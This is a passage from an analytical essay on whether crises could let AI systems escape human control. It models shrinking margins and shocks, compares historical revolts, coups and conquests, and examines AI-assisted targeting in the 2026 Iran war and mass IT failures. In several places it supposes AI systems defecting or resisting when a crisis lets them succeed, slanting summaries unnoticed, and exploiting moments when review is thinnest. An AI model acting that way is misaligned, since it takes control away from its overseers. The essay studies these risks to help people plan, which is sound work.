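If rebuilding exactly offset the growth of AI power, the margin would stay at M and crossings would occur at the constant rate r·exp(−M/s). That is about once in 33 years with a margin of 30 points and about once in 670 years with 60 points. Doubling the margin from 30 to 60 points would make crossings about twenty times rarer, which looks very worthwhile.

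This result depends entirely on the exponential distribution. Some quantities have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under an exponential distribution. For example, under a power law with exponent 1, the chance that a shock exceeds x is proportional to 1/x, so doubling the margin only halves the rate of crossings. If a 30-point margin gives a crossing every 33 years, a 60-point margin gives one every 67 years, and getting to 670 years would take a 600-point margin.

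Ordinary experience might not reveal which of these worlds a country lives in. When both versions give the same crossing rate at 30 points, the median shock takes about 7 points in the exponential version and only 3 in the heavy-tailed one. Most crises in the heavy-tailed world are therefore *milder*, and a government could get through several decades of them and conclude that its margin was ample. (With a shrinking margin, the milder typical shocks bring the earlier results down somewhat, from 38 to 26 percent and from 85 to 70 percent.)

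A closely connected economy gives some reason to expect heavy tails. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, argue that connections protect people from small disruptions, because supplies can flow to wherever they run short, but also let large failures spread. They borrow the image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. This doesn't establish a power law, let alone one with exponent 1. We need evidence from wars, pandemics and other real shocks to estimate how heavy the tails are, and that evidence is thinnest for the largest events, which matter most here.

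### Effects on AI power, and how long a shortfall lasts

The calculation so far assumes that shocks leave latent AI power unchanged, but some would also cut off the electricity and repairs that data centres need. If each shock removes half as much AI power as human response capacity, the margin falls by half as much as before, or 5 points on average. With a steady margin of 30 points, this has the same effect as doubling the margin to 60 points.

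Emergency delegation has the opposite effect. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) includes the hypotheses that wars short of great-power conflict make misaligned AI more likely to be deployed, more likely to get risky access and harder to detect. According to the paper, these links have less evidence than those from such wars to great-power escalation or terrorism. If delegation increases the size of each shock by half, the average shock removes 15 points.

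A crossing also matters only if it lasts longer than resistance would need. Insurance mathematicians call this idea "Parisian ruin", which Dassios and Wu introduced in 2008. An insurer is ruined only if its surplus stays below zero without a break for a set length of time. In *Parisian ruin with random deficit-dependent delays for spectrally negative Lévy processes* (2021), that length depends on how deep the deficit is. This suits the AI case because systems that could only just outmatch people might need months to make their position safe, while systems with an overwhelming advantage might need days.

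The table shows the effect of each change by itself. In the last row, shortfalls last three months on average, with exponentially distributed lengths, and resistance needs three months to succeed. About 37 percent of shortfalls therefore last long enough for resistance to succeed.

| Version of the model | Margin falls 1 point a month | Margin falls 0.25 points a month | Margin steady at 30 points |
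|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 38% | 85% | Once in 33 years |
| Shocks also cut AI power, by half as much | 22% | 63% | Once in 670 years |
| Delegation makes each shock half as large again | 48% | 93% | Once in 12 years |
| Crossing must last three months | 16% | 50% | Once in 91 years |

The steady-margin column is the most sensitive. Fairly modest disagreements about how a crisis affects AI power change its result from once in 12 years to once in 670 years. To judge whether a given margin is enough, a planner would therefore learn more by studying how particular crises affect data centres and permissions than by better estimating how often crises happen.

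Even a crossing that lasts long enough might not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a claim of irreversible loss needs a separate argument for why realistic ways of restoring human control would remain closed. Someone who has shown only that people would fail to recover within a year, for example, should claim only that. The percentages in the table are chances that resistance could start and hold for a time, so they are upper limits on the chance that a crisis makes AI power decisive.

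Some effects of a shock outlast it. For example, officials who give AI systems extra access in an emergency may never take it back. If each shock left a permanent loss of 2 points, the average decline would increase by 0.1 points a month, and the slow case would reach zero in calm conditions after about 86 months instead of 120. *Reliability Analysis of Systems Subject To Mutually Dependent Competing Failure Processes* (2019) models a similar effect, in which a system that survives a large shock wears out faster afterwards.

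Surviving a shock can also make a system stronger. Cirillo and Hüsler give the example of a new turbine. Some early loads strengthen it, but after the first damaging load it can only get weaker. Societies, unlike turbines, can repair themselves after damage. After a frightening month with its AI systems, a country might well cut back their permissions, restore the night shift, and end up with a larger margin than before. The model does not predict which of these reactions is more likely.

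### When losing capacity makes it easier to lose more

The basic model also assumes that a shock does its damage once, but a loss of capacity can cause further losses. *Disempowerment spirals*, an essay on how complex systems fail, describes feedback loops in which a threat weakens someone's ability to respond to it, which lets it do more damage. One example is HIV, which attacks the immune system that would normally fight it. Patients then die of infections that would otherwise have been minor.

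The essay divides response capacity into reasoning (which includes noticing the problem), implementing a response, and coordinating with others. In the opening example of the country under attack, the cut cables damage reasoning and the call-up of engineers damages implementation. Coordination suffers too if regional offices stop trusting instructions from the capital and can't agree on when to switch anything off. Each loss makes the others worse, since engineers who can't see the system need more time for every check, and overworked engineers approve more changes without reading them.

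Suppose we add to the model that each point lost causes the loss of another half point, which causes the loss of another quarter, and so on. The total loss would then be twice the original shock, and a steady 30-point margin would reach zero about once every seven or eight years instead of once every 33. If each lost point caused the loss of another whole point, the total would keep growing without limit.

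A spiral also means that a margin can be positive after the shock and still run out. Suppose a shock takes 16 points from a margin of 30, leaving 14. If the next rounds take 8, 4 and 2, nothing is left. Unless somebody breaks the loop, the country is already on course to lose its whole margin when it still has 14 points. The essay calls this point a "critical threshold" and argues that it typically comes well before the final collapse, so people should pay more attention to containing problems early and less to how the final stage would go.

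The essay also acknowledges that it has no tight argument for its main thesis, that most existential risks would involve such a spiral. Its examples are diseases, cults, failing companies and criminal takeovers, and spirals are easy to find among cases chosen because they went badly. However, the essay suggests near the end that collapse may be easiest when one threat greatly reduces people's ability to respond and others then take over, which is very close to the crisis claim.

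In the LessWrong discussion of *Disempowerment spirals*, a commenter objected that people tend to strengthen their defences once a threat does real damage. Few people took airport security seriously before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and afterwards the US government overreacted. The commenter was more worried about a strike that destroys the defences in one day, before anyone can react. This is a good objection to spirals that take months, and it suggests that some losses of capacity would lead to recovery instead of further losses. The objection is weaker if the people who would have to respond are already fighting a war.

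Another commenter compared institutions past their threshold to failing banks, which weaken slowly and then collapse suddenly. An organisation often can't tell whether it can still do something until it tries. So a government might cross zero without noticing until it ordered an AI system to shut down and the order had no effect.

### Shocks as part of a larger system

Arnscheidt and colleagues give a more general account of how a disturbance grows into a catastrophe. They distinguish *hazards*, the events that could do harm, from *vulnerability*, the property of a society that determines how much harm a hazard does. *Amplification* is the process by which the harm becomes much larger than the hazard's direct impact. For example, the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 and caused billions of dollars in lost trade.

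In the shock model, r and s describe the hazards, a low margin is a vulnerability, and the halving series in the previous example is a simple kind of amplification. The comparison is mainly useful for showing how much the basic model leaves to chance. In the model, the shock comes from outside and its size is random. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that collapse may start with a particular hazard but plays out through feedbacks inside the society. Two countries could therefore suffer the same cyberattack and lose very different numbers of points.

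Their fourth concept, *latent risk*, fits AI especially well. It means risk that stays dormant under one set of conditions and becomes active under another. Their example is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying might work for decades, but if a war stopped it, the planet would warm very quickly. The danger would exist from the start of the spraying, but nobody would feel it until the war. Similarly, a ministry creates a latent risk when it gives an AI system access that people could not take back during an emergency. The risk would cause no incidents in calm years, so people could not detect it from a record of past incidents.

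Arnscheidt and colleagues caution that their framework isn't a complete causal model, and that it is hard to describe risk as separate hazards with separate probabilities when the hazards trigger each other or build up slowly. This problem is worse in the shock model, which assumes that shocks are independent. If each shock took six months to wear off, there would be about a 26 percent chance of another arriving in that time.

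US federal emergency managers were still working on the floods around Asheville when the Los Angeles fires broke out and strained their resources further, according to *Updating Mental Models of Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology). The article also argues that the time between shocks has shortened. But *Dynamics of the polycrisis* (Delannoy, Verzier et al., 2025), which studied national shocks from 1970 to 2019, found that overlaps between them levelled off or declined in every region after 2000. Overlap is therefore a good reason to worry about a particular bad year, but not yet a reason to assume that every year is getting worse.

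Slow erosion and sudden shocks can also make each other worse. *When Systems Fail* (Jensen, 2020) describes how the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a government body on cyber defence, tested its strategies against two scenarios. "Slow Burn" was a year of escalating incidents that wore the system down until it failed, and "Break Glass" was a sudden collapse. Jensen, who designed the tests, thinks that failure rarely comes from one shock alone. The model includes both a decline and shocks, but the shocks don't change the pace of the decline. This is probably too optimistic for a society that is also running out of trained people.

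### Missing from the model

A single number for the margin leaves out important details. A country with thousands of excellent engineers may have almost no capacity to respond if there is no agreement on who may order a shutdown. Its margin could also be comfortable for the freight system and negative for the power grid. AI power can also grow in jumps, as hacking ability did between OpenAI's models in 2026.

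Arnscheidt and colleagues describe global catastrophe as a case of "deep uncertainty", in which people can't agree on the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. So applying the 85 percent figure to a real country would be a misuse of it. The formula is more reliable for comparisons, such as how the result changes when the decline is slower or the tails are heavier.

The model's most important omission is whether any AI system would defect. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a country's AI systems are disposed to resist whenever they could succeed. If that disposition never changes, the chance that they first resist during a crisis drops from 85 percent to between 8 and 9 percent in the slow case, and from 38 percent to just under 4 percent in the fast one. If the systems or their circumstances change between crises, so that each crisis brings a new one-in-ten chance, the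 figure for the slow case is about 17 percent.

The systems would also have to recognise the opportunity, and many of them might have to act on it at about the same time. If they are disposed to resist, a society that survives every crisis will still face the problem later if it lets the margin shrink to zero. The one-in-ten figure is invented, like the others, and calculations about margins and shocks can't produce a better one.

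## Checking the claim against revolts and coups in times of crisis

History offers a partial test of whether outside shocks turn groups with latent power into successful challengers. Soldiers could often overthrow the governments they serve, and workers and peasants greatly outnumber the police, yet most of them obey most of the time. If wars and economic slumps regularly led these groups to rebel and win, the claim that a crisis could suddenly let AI resist human control would have strong precedents.

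### Weaker states and cheaper revolts

In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), the sociologist Theda Skocpol compares the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. She argues that revolutionaries did not bring down the old regimes by themselves. Competition with stronger states abroad forced rulers to raise more money and soldiers, landed elites resisted the reforms this required, and eventually the administration and the army broke down. Peasant revolts could then spread because the authorities could no longer crush them.

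Russia is the clearest example. In 1905, during a losing war with Japan, workers went on strike and peasants burned manor houses. The government made peace, most of the army stayed loyal, and troops put down the revolts. In 1917, in the third year of a much larger war, soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds instead of shooting at them, and the tsar abdicated about a week after the protests began. Many of the grievances were the same both times, but by 1917 the state had lost its ability to respond. Under the crisis claim, people would lose their ability to respond to AI in much the same way.

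Skocpol built her argument mainly on countries that had revolutions, so it doesn't show how often weakened states survive. In 1990 the political scientist Barbara Geddes tested the argument on Latin American countries. She found several that had lost wars but had no revolution afterward. Bolivia fitted the theory, with a defeat in 1935 and a revolution in 1952, but Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a comparable defeat.

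Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, explain the effect of a crisis differently. In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. A revolt destroys part of the current period's income, but afterwards the poor permanently keep some of the elite's assets. A recession leaves less income to destroy, so revolting costs less, while the later gains stay the same. Suppose a revolt would destroy 60 percent of a year's income and bring later gains worth 50. If the poor normally earn 100, revolting would cost them 60, which is more than they would gain. A recession that cuts their income to 70 lowers the cost to 42, making a revolt worthwhile.

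The elite could buy off the poor with cash, but everyone knows the payments may stop once the economy recovers and the threat of revolt fades. The elite therefore sometimes has to offer something harder to take back, such as the vote. The rich also lose less by staging a coup during a recession, and they may use one to end a democracy that taxes them heavily.

In this model, a revolt always succeeds if enough of the poor take part. A recession makes them more willing to revolt but doesn't weaken the elite's ability to stop them, whereas the crisis claim is mainly about people's ability to stop AI systems. AI systems also have no harvest or wage to lose by defecting. In Christiano's account, they risk losing future influence if people catch and replace them, and a crisis reduces that risk only by weakening those people. Skocpol's explanation is therefore the closer analogy. But Acemoglu and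 Robinson's reasoning about promises may still apply, since any challenger with a temporary advantage has a reason to make it permanent.

### Rainfall, prices and rebellion

Measuring how much economic shocks contribute to civil conflict is difficult because wars also damage economies, so a correlation between poverty and war doesn't show which caused which. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, avoided this problem by using rainfall, which rebels can't influence. They isolated the part of economic growth that rainfall explained and tested whether conflict followed when that part fell.

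A study of 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999 found that a fall of 5 percentage points in economic growth raised the chance of civil conflict the next year by more than 12 percentage points. This is a large effect, given that 27 percent of all country-years had a conflict and that growth often varied by 5 points or more. The effect was not noticeably smaller in richer or more democratic countries.

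Ciccone (2011) disputed the result in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*. Miguel and colleagues had measured the change in rainfall from one year to the next, which can be negative because the second year was dry or because the first was unusually wet. Ciccone showed that their result came from high rainfall two years before a conflict, which is hard to explain as hardship. He found no robust link between rainfall and conflict in data through 2009.

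In their reply, *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011), Miguel and Satyanath reran the analysis with rainfall levels. The effect of a 5-point fall in growth shrank from about 13 points to about 10 and narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5 percent level. They also found that rainfall no longer predicted African growth after 1999, so the lack of a link between rain and war in later years doesn't show that economic shocks have no effect on the risk of war.

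In a related dispute about democracy, the two sides reversed roles. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) studied sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2004 and estimated that a temporary 1 percent fall in income raises the chance that an autocracy becomes a democracy by 1.3 percentage points. The average chance was 3.6 percent a year. In countries with small farming sectors, where rain barely affected income, the study found no significant effect of rain on democracy either. But *Economic Shocks and Democratization in Africa* (Barron, Miguel and Satyanath, 2013) reported that the finding fails several robustness checks.

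Ciccone and Ismailov (2021), in *Rainfall, Agricultural Output and Persistent Democratization*, later studied more countries over a longer period. They found that both droughts and very wet years made democratization more likely in the world's most agricultural countries, and that the new democracies tended to outlast the bad weather. If this is right, a brief shock can have a lasting effect on who holds power.

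The evidence on coups is also mixed. Brückner and Ciccone found no significant effect of rainfall on coups against African democracies, although they had only 255 country-years of data. *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports that falls in growth caused by short-run weather shocks make coup attempts more likely. Estimates that don't use weather to isolate the shock are close to zero.

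Other researchers have used world prices for each country's exports instead of rain. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) found that price shocks had no effect on new conflicts, even when the shocks were large and the countries were already at high risk. In a 2011 working paper, they also found little evidence of an effect on coups, and suspected that errors and publication bias had distorted earlier research.

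*Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025) reanalysed Bazzi and Blattman's data on 118 countries from 1957 to 2007. Bazzi and Blattman had updated each country's mix of exports over time, so their price index also picked up changes in what the country sold. When Ciccone held the mix fixed, a fairly typical rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) cut the chance of a civil war starting by about 30 percent. He also cites a review of natural experiments by Blair and colleagues, who found that higher prices for farm goods reduce conflict but higher prices for oil and gas increase it, so a windfall can also cause fighting.

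Hardship probably causes some additional fighting in poor farming societies, though the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure the shock. The best-supported explanation is that good harvests and prices give potential fighters better alternatives, which has no obvious equivalent for AI systems. The evidence that shocks matter because they weaken the state is weaker. Bazzi and Blattman found slight evidence that rising prices shorten existing wars and make them less deadly, possibly because richer governments fight rebels more effectively.

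Most of these studies also count attempts rather than victories. Miguel and colleagues counted any conflict between a government and an armed group that killed at least 25 people in a year, which is far less than taking over a country. Coups have a much clearer record of success. Political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Coup plotters usually start with weapons, official positions and their colleagues' trust. An AI system that already runs part of a country's defence software is more like them in this respect than like a rebel outside the government.

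### Hidden opposition before 1989

A shock may also reveal opposition that nobody had noticed. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, published some months before the Berlin Wall fell, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. A government can therefore look unshakeable and then lose its support after a minor event makes the opposition seem slightly larger.

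In a hypothetical group of ten citizens who all want change, one will protest alone, two will join once two others are protesting, and six will join once there are three, four, five, six, seven and eight protesters respectively. The last will never join. The first protester stays alone because nobody is willing to be second. If one of the two cautious citizens becomes slightly braver and joins after seeing a single protester, the other follows, and then the next six join one by one. Nine people end up protesting because one of them changed slightly, and an opinion poll beforehand would have revealed very little if everyone lied to the pollster.

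Kuran explains the East European revolutions of 1989 in the same way. People had hidden their views and so misled the authorities, foreign observers and one another about how much support the governments had. In Leipzig, the Monday demonstrations grew from about a thousand people in early September to about 70,000 on 9 October. No war or famine had struck East Germany, but people had seen Hungary open its border and had reason to think that Soviet troops would stay in their barracks.

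Kuran's theory bears mainly on the fourth premise, that earlier observation doesn't cover the case. Decades of obedience were poor evidence of how East Germans would behave once protest could succeed. But a contented population would also have obeyed, so no one can use the theory to identify in advance which governments are in danger. After a revolution, it is easy to explain what happened by citing hidden opposition.

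People and AI systems may also differ in how well they can keep up the pretence. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran said that people dislike falsifying their preferences and find it a strain. That strain can show up in jokes, private complaints and banned books. Nobody knows whether an AI system with hidden aims would be under any similar strain.

### The Inca and the Manchus

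Writers on AI risk often cite the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, uses it to argue that a small but superior force can win by seizing a few levers of power. Francisco Pizarro had only a few hundred men when he captured the emperor Atahualpa, and he benefited from a civil war and disease.

The basic facts are right. Pizarro had 168 men at Cajamarca in November 1532, and Atahualpa had only just defeated his half-brother Huáscar. The brothers' war followed the death of their father, Huayna Capac, in the 1520s. Many historians think he died of smallpox, which had spread south from earlier Spanish settlements, though some doubt that smallpox had reached Peru by then. If it had, the epidemic was a crisis that Pizarro's expedition had not caused, because other Europeans had brought the disease.

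But historians give the handful of Spaniards much less of the credit. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall stresses the role of disease and native allies. Peoples such as the Cañari and the Huanca, who resented Inca rule, supplied Pizarro with warriors, porters and food. The conquest was also slow. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, besieged them in Cuzco with a huge army, and an independent Inca state held out at Vilcabamba until 1572. Capturing the emperor gave Pizarro an enormous advantage, but the Spaniards needed four decades and many allies to make their victory irreversible.

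Pizarro also came from outside, whereas the AI systems in the crisis claim already work for the society they might resist. The same essay includes a closer parallel. In 1644 rebels took Beijing, and the last Ming emperor to rule there killed himself. The Ming general Wu Sangui let the Manchus through a pass in the Great Wall and fought the rebels alongside them. The Manchus stayed, and their Qing dynasty came to rule all of China. This resembles emergency delegation because Wu, facing one enemy, gave access to a stronger force that he couldn't later remove. Unlike most deployed AI, though, the Manchus had been an open enemy for decades, so Wu knew a good deal about the risk.

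### Crises that governments survive

A fair count of crises has to include those in which challengers failed or never appeared, as well as the conquests and revolutions that people remember and writers use as analogies. In the historical survey *From Regions to the World*, Davies (2024) distinguishes crises that end in recovery, transformation or collapse, and judges collapse the least common. The Black Death killed about 40 percent of Europe's population in four years and greatly changed European society, but kings and nobles still ruled most of the continent afterwards.

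Crises can also make governments stronger. The First World War brought down the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman monarchies, but Britain and France survived heavy losses with their constitutions intact. Britain's government took control of the railways, rationed food and raised the standard rate of income tax from about 6 to 30 percent. Frightened citizens often rally to their leaders. George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51 to 90 percent within two weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

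Even the studies that find strong effects imply that most governments survive such crises. If Brückner and Ciccone's estimate holds for larger shocks, a 5 percent fall in income raises an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy from 3.6 to about 10 percent, so about nine in ten would still be autocracies a year later. A similar emergency might lead officials to watch their AI systems more closely or to give those systems more authority, and we can't tell from the human record which is more likely.

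### What carries over to AI

Several differences favour the people trying to keep control of AI. Developers can inspect a model's internal workings, run the same copy through thousands of invented crises, and retrain it if they dislike the result. No government could rerun the Leipzig protests to see what would have stopped them. But these advantages depend on the tests working, and METR's review of Anthropic gave some reason to doubt that they do.

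Other differences make AI harder to judge. Rebels usually have known grievances, such as hunger or taxes. Researchers can interview them, and a government can sometimes make peace by giving them what they want. An AI system can answer questions about its aims, but people can't assume the answers are true, and those aims might include nothing that people could safely grant. Copies of one model could also all fail for the same reason.

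Human rebels also need time to find recruits and weapons, and the African studies typically found political effects about a year after the economic shock. Many short emergencies end before a rebellion can form. AI systems could act within hours, so they might be able to use crises too brief for human rebels, but they would still have to hold on to whatever they took.

The human studies don't provide a base rate for AI. They estimate how much a shock multiplies an existing risk, and for a 5-point economic shock the estimates range from no effect to roughly a tripling. To apply a multiplier to AI, a planner would need to know how often AI systems successfully resist human control in ordinary times. No such cases are on record, but that doesn't show whether the true rate is zero or merely low. The comparison between 1905 and 1917 is more useful for planning than these estimates because it suggests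 checking whether the people who would have to stop a revolt can still act, and still follow orders, after years of crisis.

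## Assessing wars and large cyberattacks

Human revolts give no base rate for AI, but several recent wars and computer failures show how severe strain affects people, AI systems and infrastructure. The relevant effects of each event are those on people's capacity to respond, the reach of AI systems, and the power, buildings and networks that AI needs. No AI system resisted human control in any of these events. They provide evidence about how a crisis changes the balance between people and AI systems, but almost none about whether AI systems would exploit that change.

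### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck 1,000 targets within 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said the operation was nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" attack on Iraq. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

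Officers planned these strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence on one screen. It suggests targets, matches them with weapons, and assesses the damage afterwards. According to *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026), Cooper said that AI tools had cut work that took hours or even days to seconds, but that a human always makes the final decision.

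A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Each target could have received more attention than that, because many people worked in parallel and much of the checking should have happened earlier. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's list of fixed targets, which was compiled over decades, and that reviewers would normally look at the targets again a day or two before a strike.

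But some of the people who might have done that checking had gone. The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90 percent in recent years, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Spending ten minutes on each of the first day's targets would have taken that one person a week, working around the clock.

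The rush was worst at the start. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a think-tank estimate that Al-Monitor (2026) cites. An AI system looking for a moment when people were checking least carefully would probably find a better one in the first days of a war than in the later months.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards base, and US databases still listed it as a military site. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

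Accounts of the cause have changed. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and blamed human error. Albergotti's sources agreed. He argued that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

Later reports put more of the blame on hurried decisions. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", to supply targets for the start of the war. An analyst had also noticed changes at the site in 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

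In September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven. As Torpey summarises their account, Maven received the stale record along with other candidates and recommended the site for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

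These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but sped its use in decisions and left fewer chances to verify it. This seems the most likely explanation. How much difference Maven made is still uncertain. Hurried commanders could have bombed the school from a paper list, and the case against Maven rests on anonymous descriptions of a review that the Pentagon had not published by 26 November.

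### What Claude did

Maven included Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir had added to its platform in late 2024. Accounts of Claude's role differ. Klare writes that officers could use the combined system to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and simplifies the operator's work but does not directly recommend targets. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents.

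Nobody has publicly established whether Claude handled the Minab record. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company didn't know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said he thought people had obeyed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that these statements are hard to reconcile, since a company that doesn't know how its model was used can't know whether anyone followed the principle.

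This gap in knowledge matters more for the crisis claim than Claude's exact role does. Anthropic knows best how to recognise misbehaviour in its own model, but it couldn't see the classified work. The military could, but it presumably knows much less about the model. If a system in that position had begun to slant its summaries, each side would have lacked information it needed to detect the problem. Such secrecy exists in peacetime too, but in war the military has more classified work to hand over and less time to check the results.

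### Faster delegation and weaker checks

Maven had the same formal permissions on 1 March as on 27 February, and officers still approved the strikes, but people had to review more of its recommendations. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, who warns that operators' time for review is "exceedingly small" and that this makes meaningful control harder.

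An AI system can therefore gain influence in a crisis without anyone deciding to give it any. This supports the second of the claim's four premises, that a crisis reduces people's ability to respond more than it reduces AI power. A reviewer who misses an honest error at this pace would probably also miss a false entry planted by a defecting system.

This support is limited, however, because the United States chose when to start the war. Its power stations and most of its data centres were far from the fighting, so its staff were rushed but not scattered or cut off. The cuts to the civilian-harm teams also came before the war. Minab is therefore better evidence of what leaders give up for speed than of what happens to a country under attack. People also could still detect the harm after failing to prevent it. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school,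 and outside investigators soon reached the same conclusion from public evidence.

The military did less well at learning from the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out a deeper review after a notable strike, but by early July nobody had ordered one, according to Cohen. His sources said Central Command had also shared the findings from interviews with only a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them. A US official said the independent investigation replaced the usual review. The gradualist argument depends on people studying failures and fixing them, but a war gives officials strong reasons to keep failures secret.

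They fixed some problems, mostly by adding more AI. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes, and Maven now rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The new checks have reportedly caught some anomalies and might well have saved the school. But they also make the people who approve strikes more dependent on the same system for both the recommendation and the warning. The safety margin may have gone up or down, depending on whether anyone still checks targets independently.

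### Bombed data centres, cut cables and stricter command

War also damages the infrastructure AI needs. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions. AI services that ran only at those sites would have stopped, while those with copies in Europe or America could have carried on if their users still had a connection.

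Cable cuts have been less damaging so far. In September 2025, cuts to undersea cables in the Red Sea slowed internet traffic between Asia, the Middle East and Europe. Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic, with longer delays. The likely cause was a ship's anchor, so this was probably an accident rather than an attack, although the region is dangerous. On 31 December 2025, Finnish authorities seized a cargo ship, the *Fitburg*, on suspicion of damaging a telecoms cable to Estonia, but the cable's owner kept its services running. Losing one or two cables has little effect on a well-connected country but could be much more serious for an island that has only two.

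Governments can cut internet connections far more thoroughly than ship anchors that damage undersea cables. During its twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, Iran shut off nearly all public access to the global internet, partly for fear of cyberattacks. An AI service based abroad would have lost almost all access to the country within hours, but the shutdown would not have stopped AI running on computers inside Iran. Iranians lost news, contact with relatives abroad and many of their ordinary tools, which shows that a frightened government can and will take drastic steps.

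Military commanders can also be stricter about suppliers in wartime. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February, the day before the war, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Klare reported in May that the Pentagon had barred Anthropic and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. In June, though, The Next Web still described Maven as running Claude.

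So the government planned to take months to remove a model it no longer wanted, even though Defense One's account suggests that Maven can work without Claude. This is one of the few public clues to how long it takes to replace an AI system in military use, but it is probably a poor guide to an emergency, because the dispute was over contract terms and a federal judge had blocked part of the Pentagon's effort to sever ties. Officers who believed a model was working against them could presumably disconnect it the same day and accept slower planning.

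Overall, the wars of 2025 and 2026 weaken the idea that a conflict leaves AI untouched while people struggle. But they offer little reassurance to a country fighting far from home, because its data centres are safe and its officers are under time pressure.

### CrowdStrike and NotPetya

The biggest recent test of how quickly people can repair a mass computer failure came on 19 July 2024, when the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows machines. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but these included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres.

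CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many machines were crashing every time they started, before they could download the correction. Some recovered after repeated restarts, but somebody had to start the others in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often after finding a 48-digit key to unlock the disk. If all 8.5 million affected machines had needed 15 minutes of work, the repairs would have taken about two million hours, or a week's work for more than 50,000 people. Technicians found ways to speed up the repairs, and six days after withdrawing the update, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97 percent of its Windows sensors were back online. Delta Air Lines had cancelled about 7,000 flights by then.

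NotPetya was deliberate and much more destructive. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence hid malicious code in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The code looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It spread by itself from Ukraine to companies around the world, including Russian ones. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

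The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took about ten days. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the attack also wiped nearly all of Maersk's roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that control who can log in to what. They all held the same records, and Maersk had relied on them to back each other up. One copy survived by chance in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline before the attack. Rebuilding would have been much harder without that copy.

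Both events support the third premise, that many systems can fail together. Thousands of otherwise unconnected organisations had outages on the same morning because they relied on the same supplier's updates. A flawed update to a widely used AI model could spread in the same way, although these cases can't show how likely that is.

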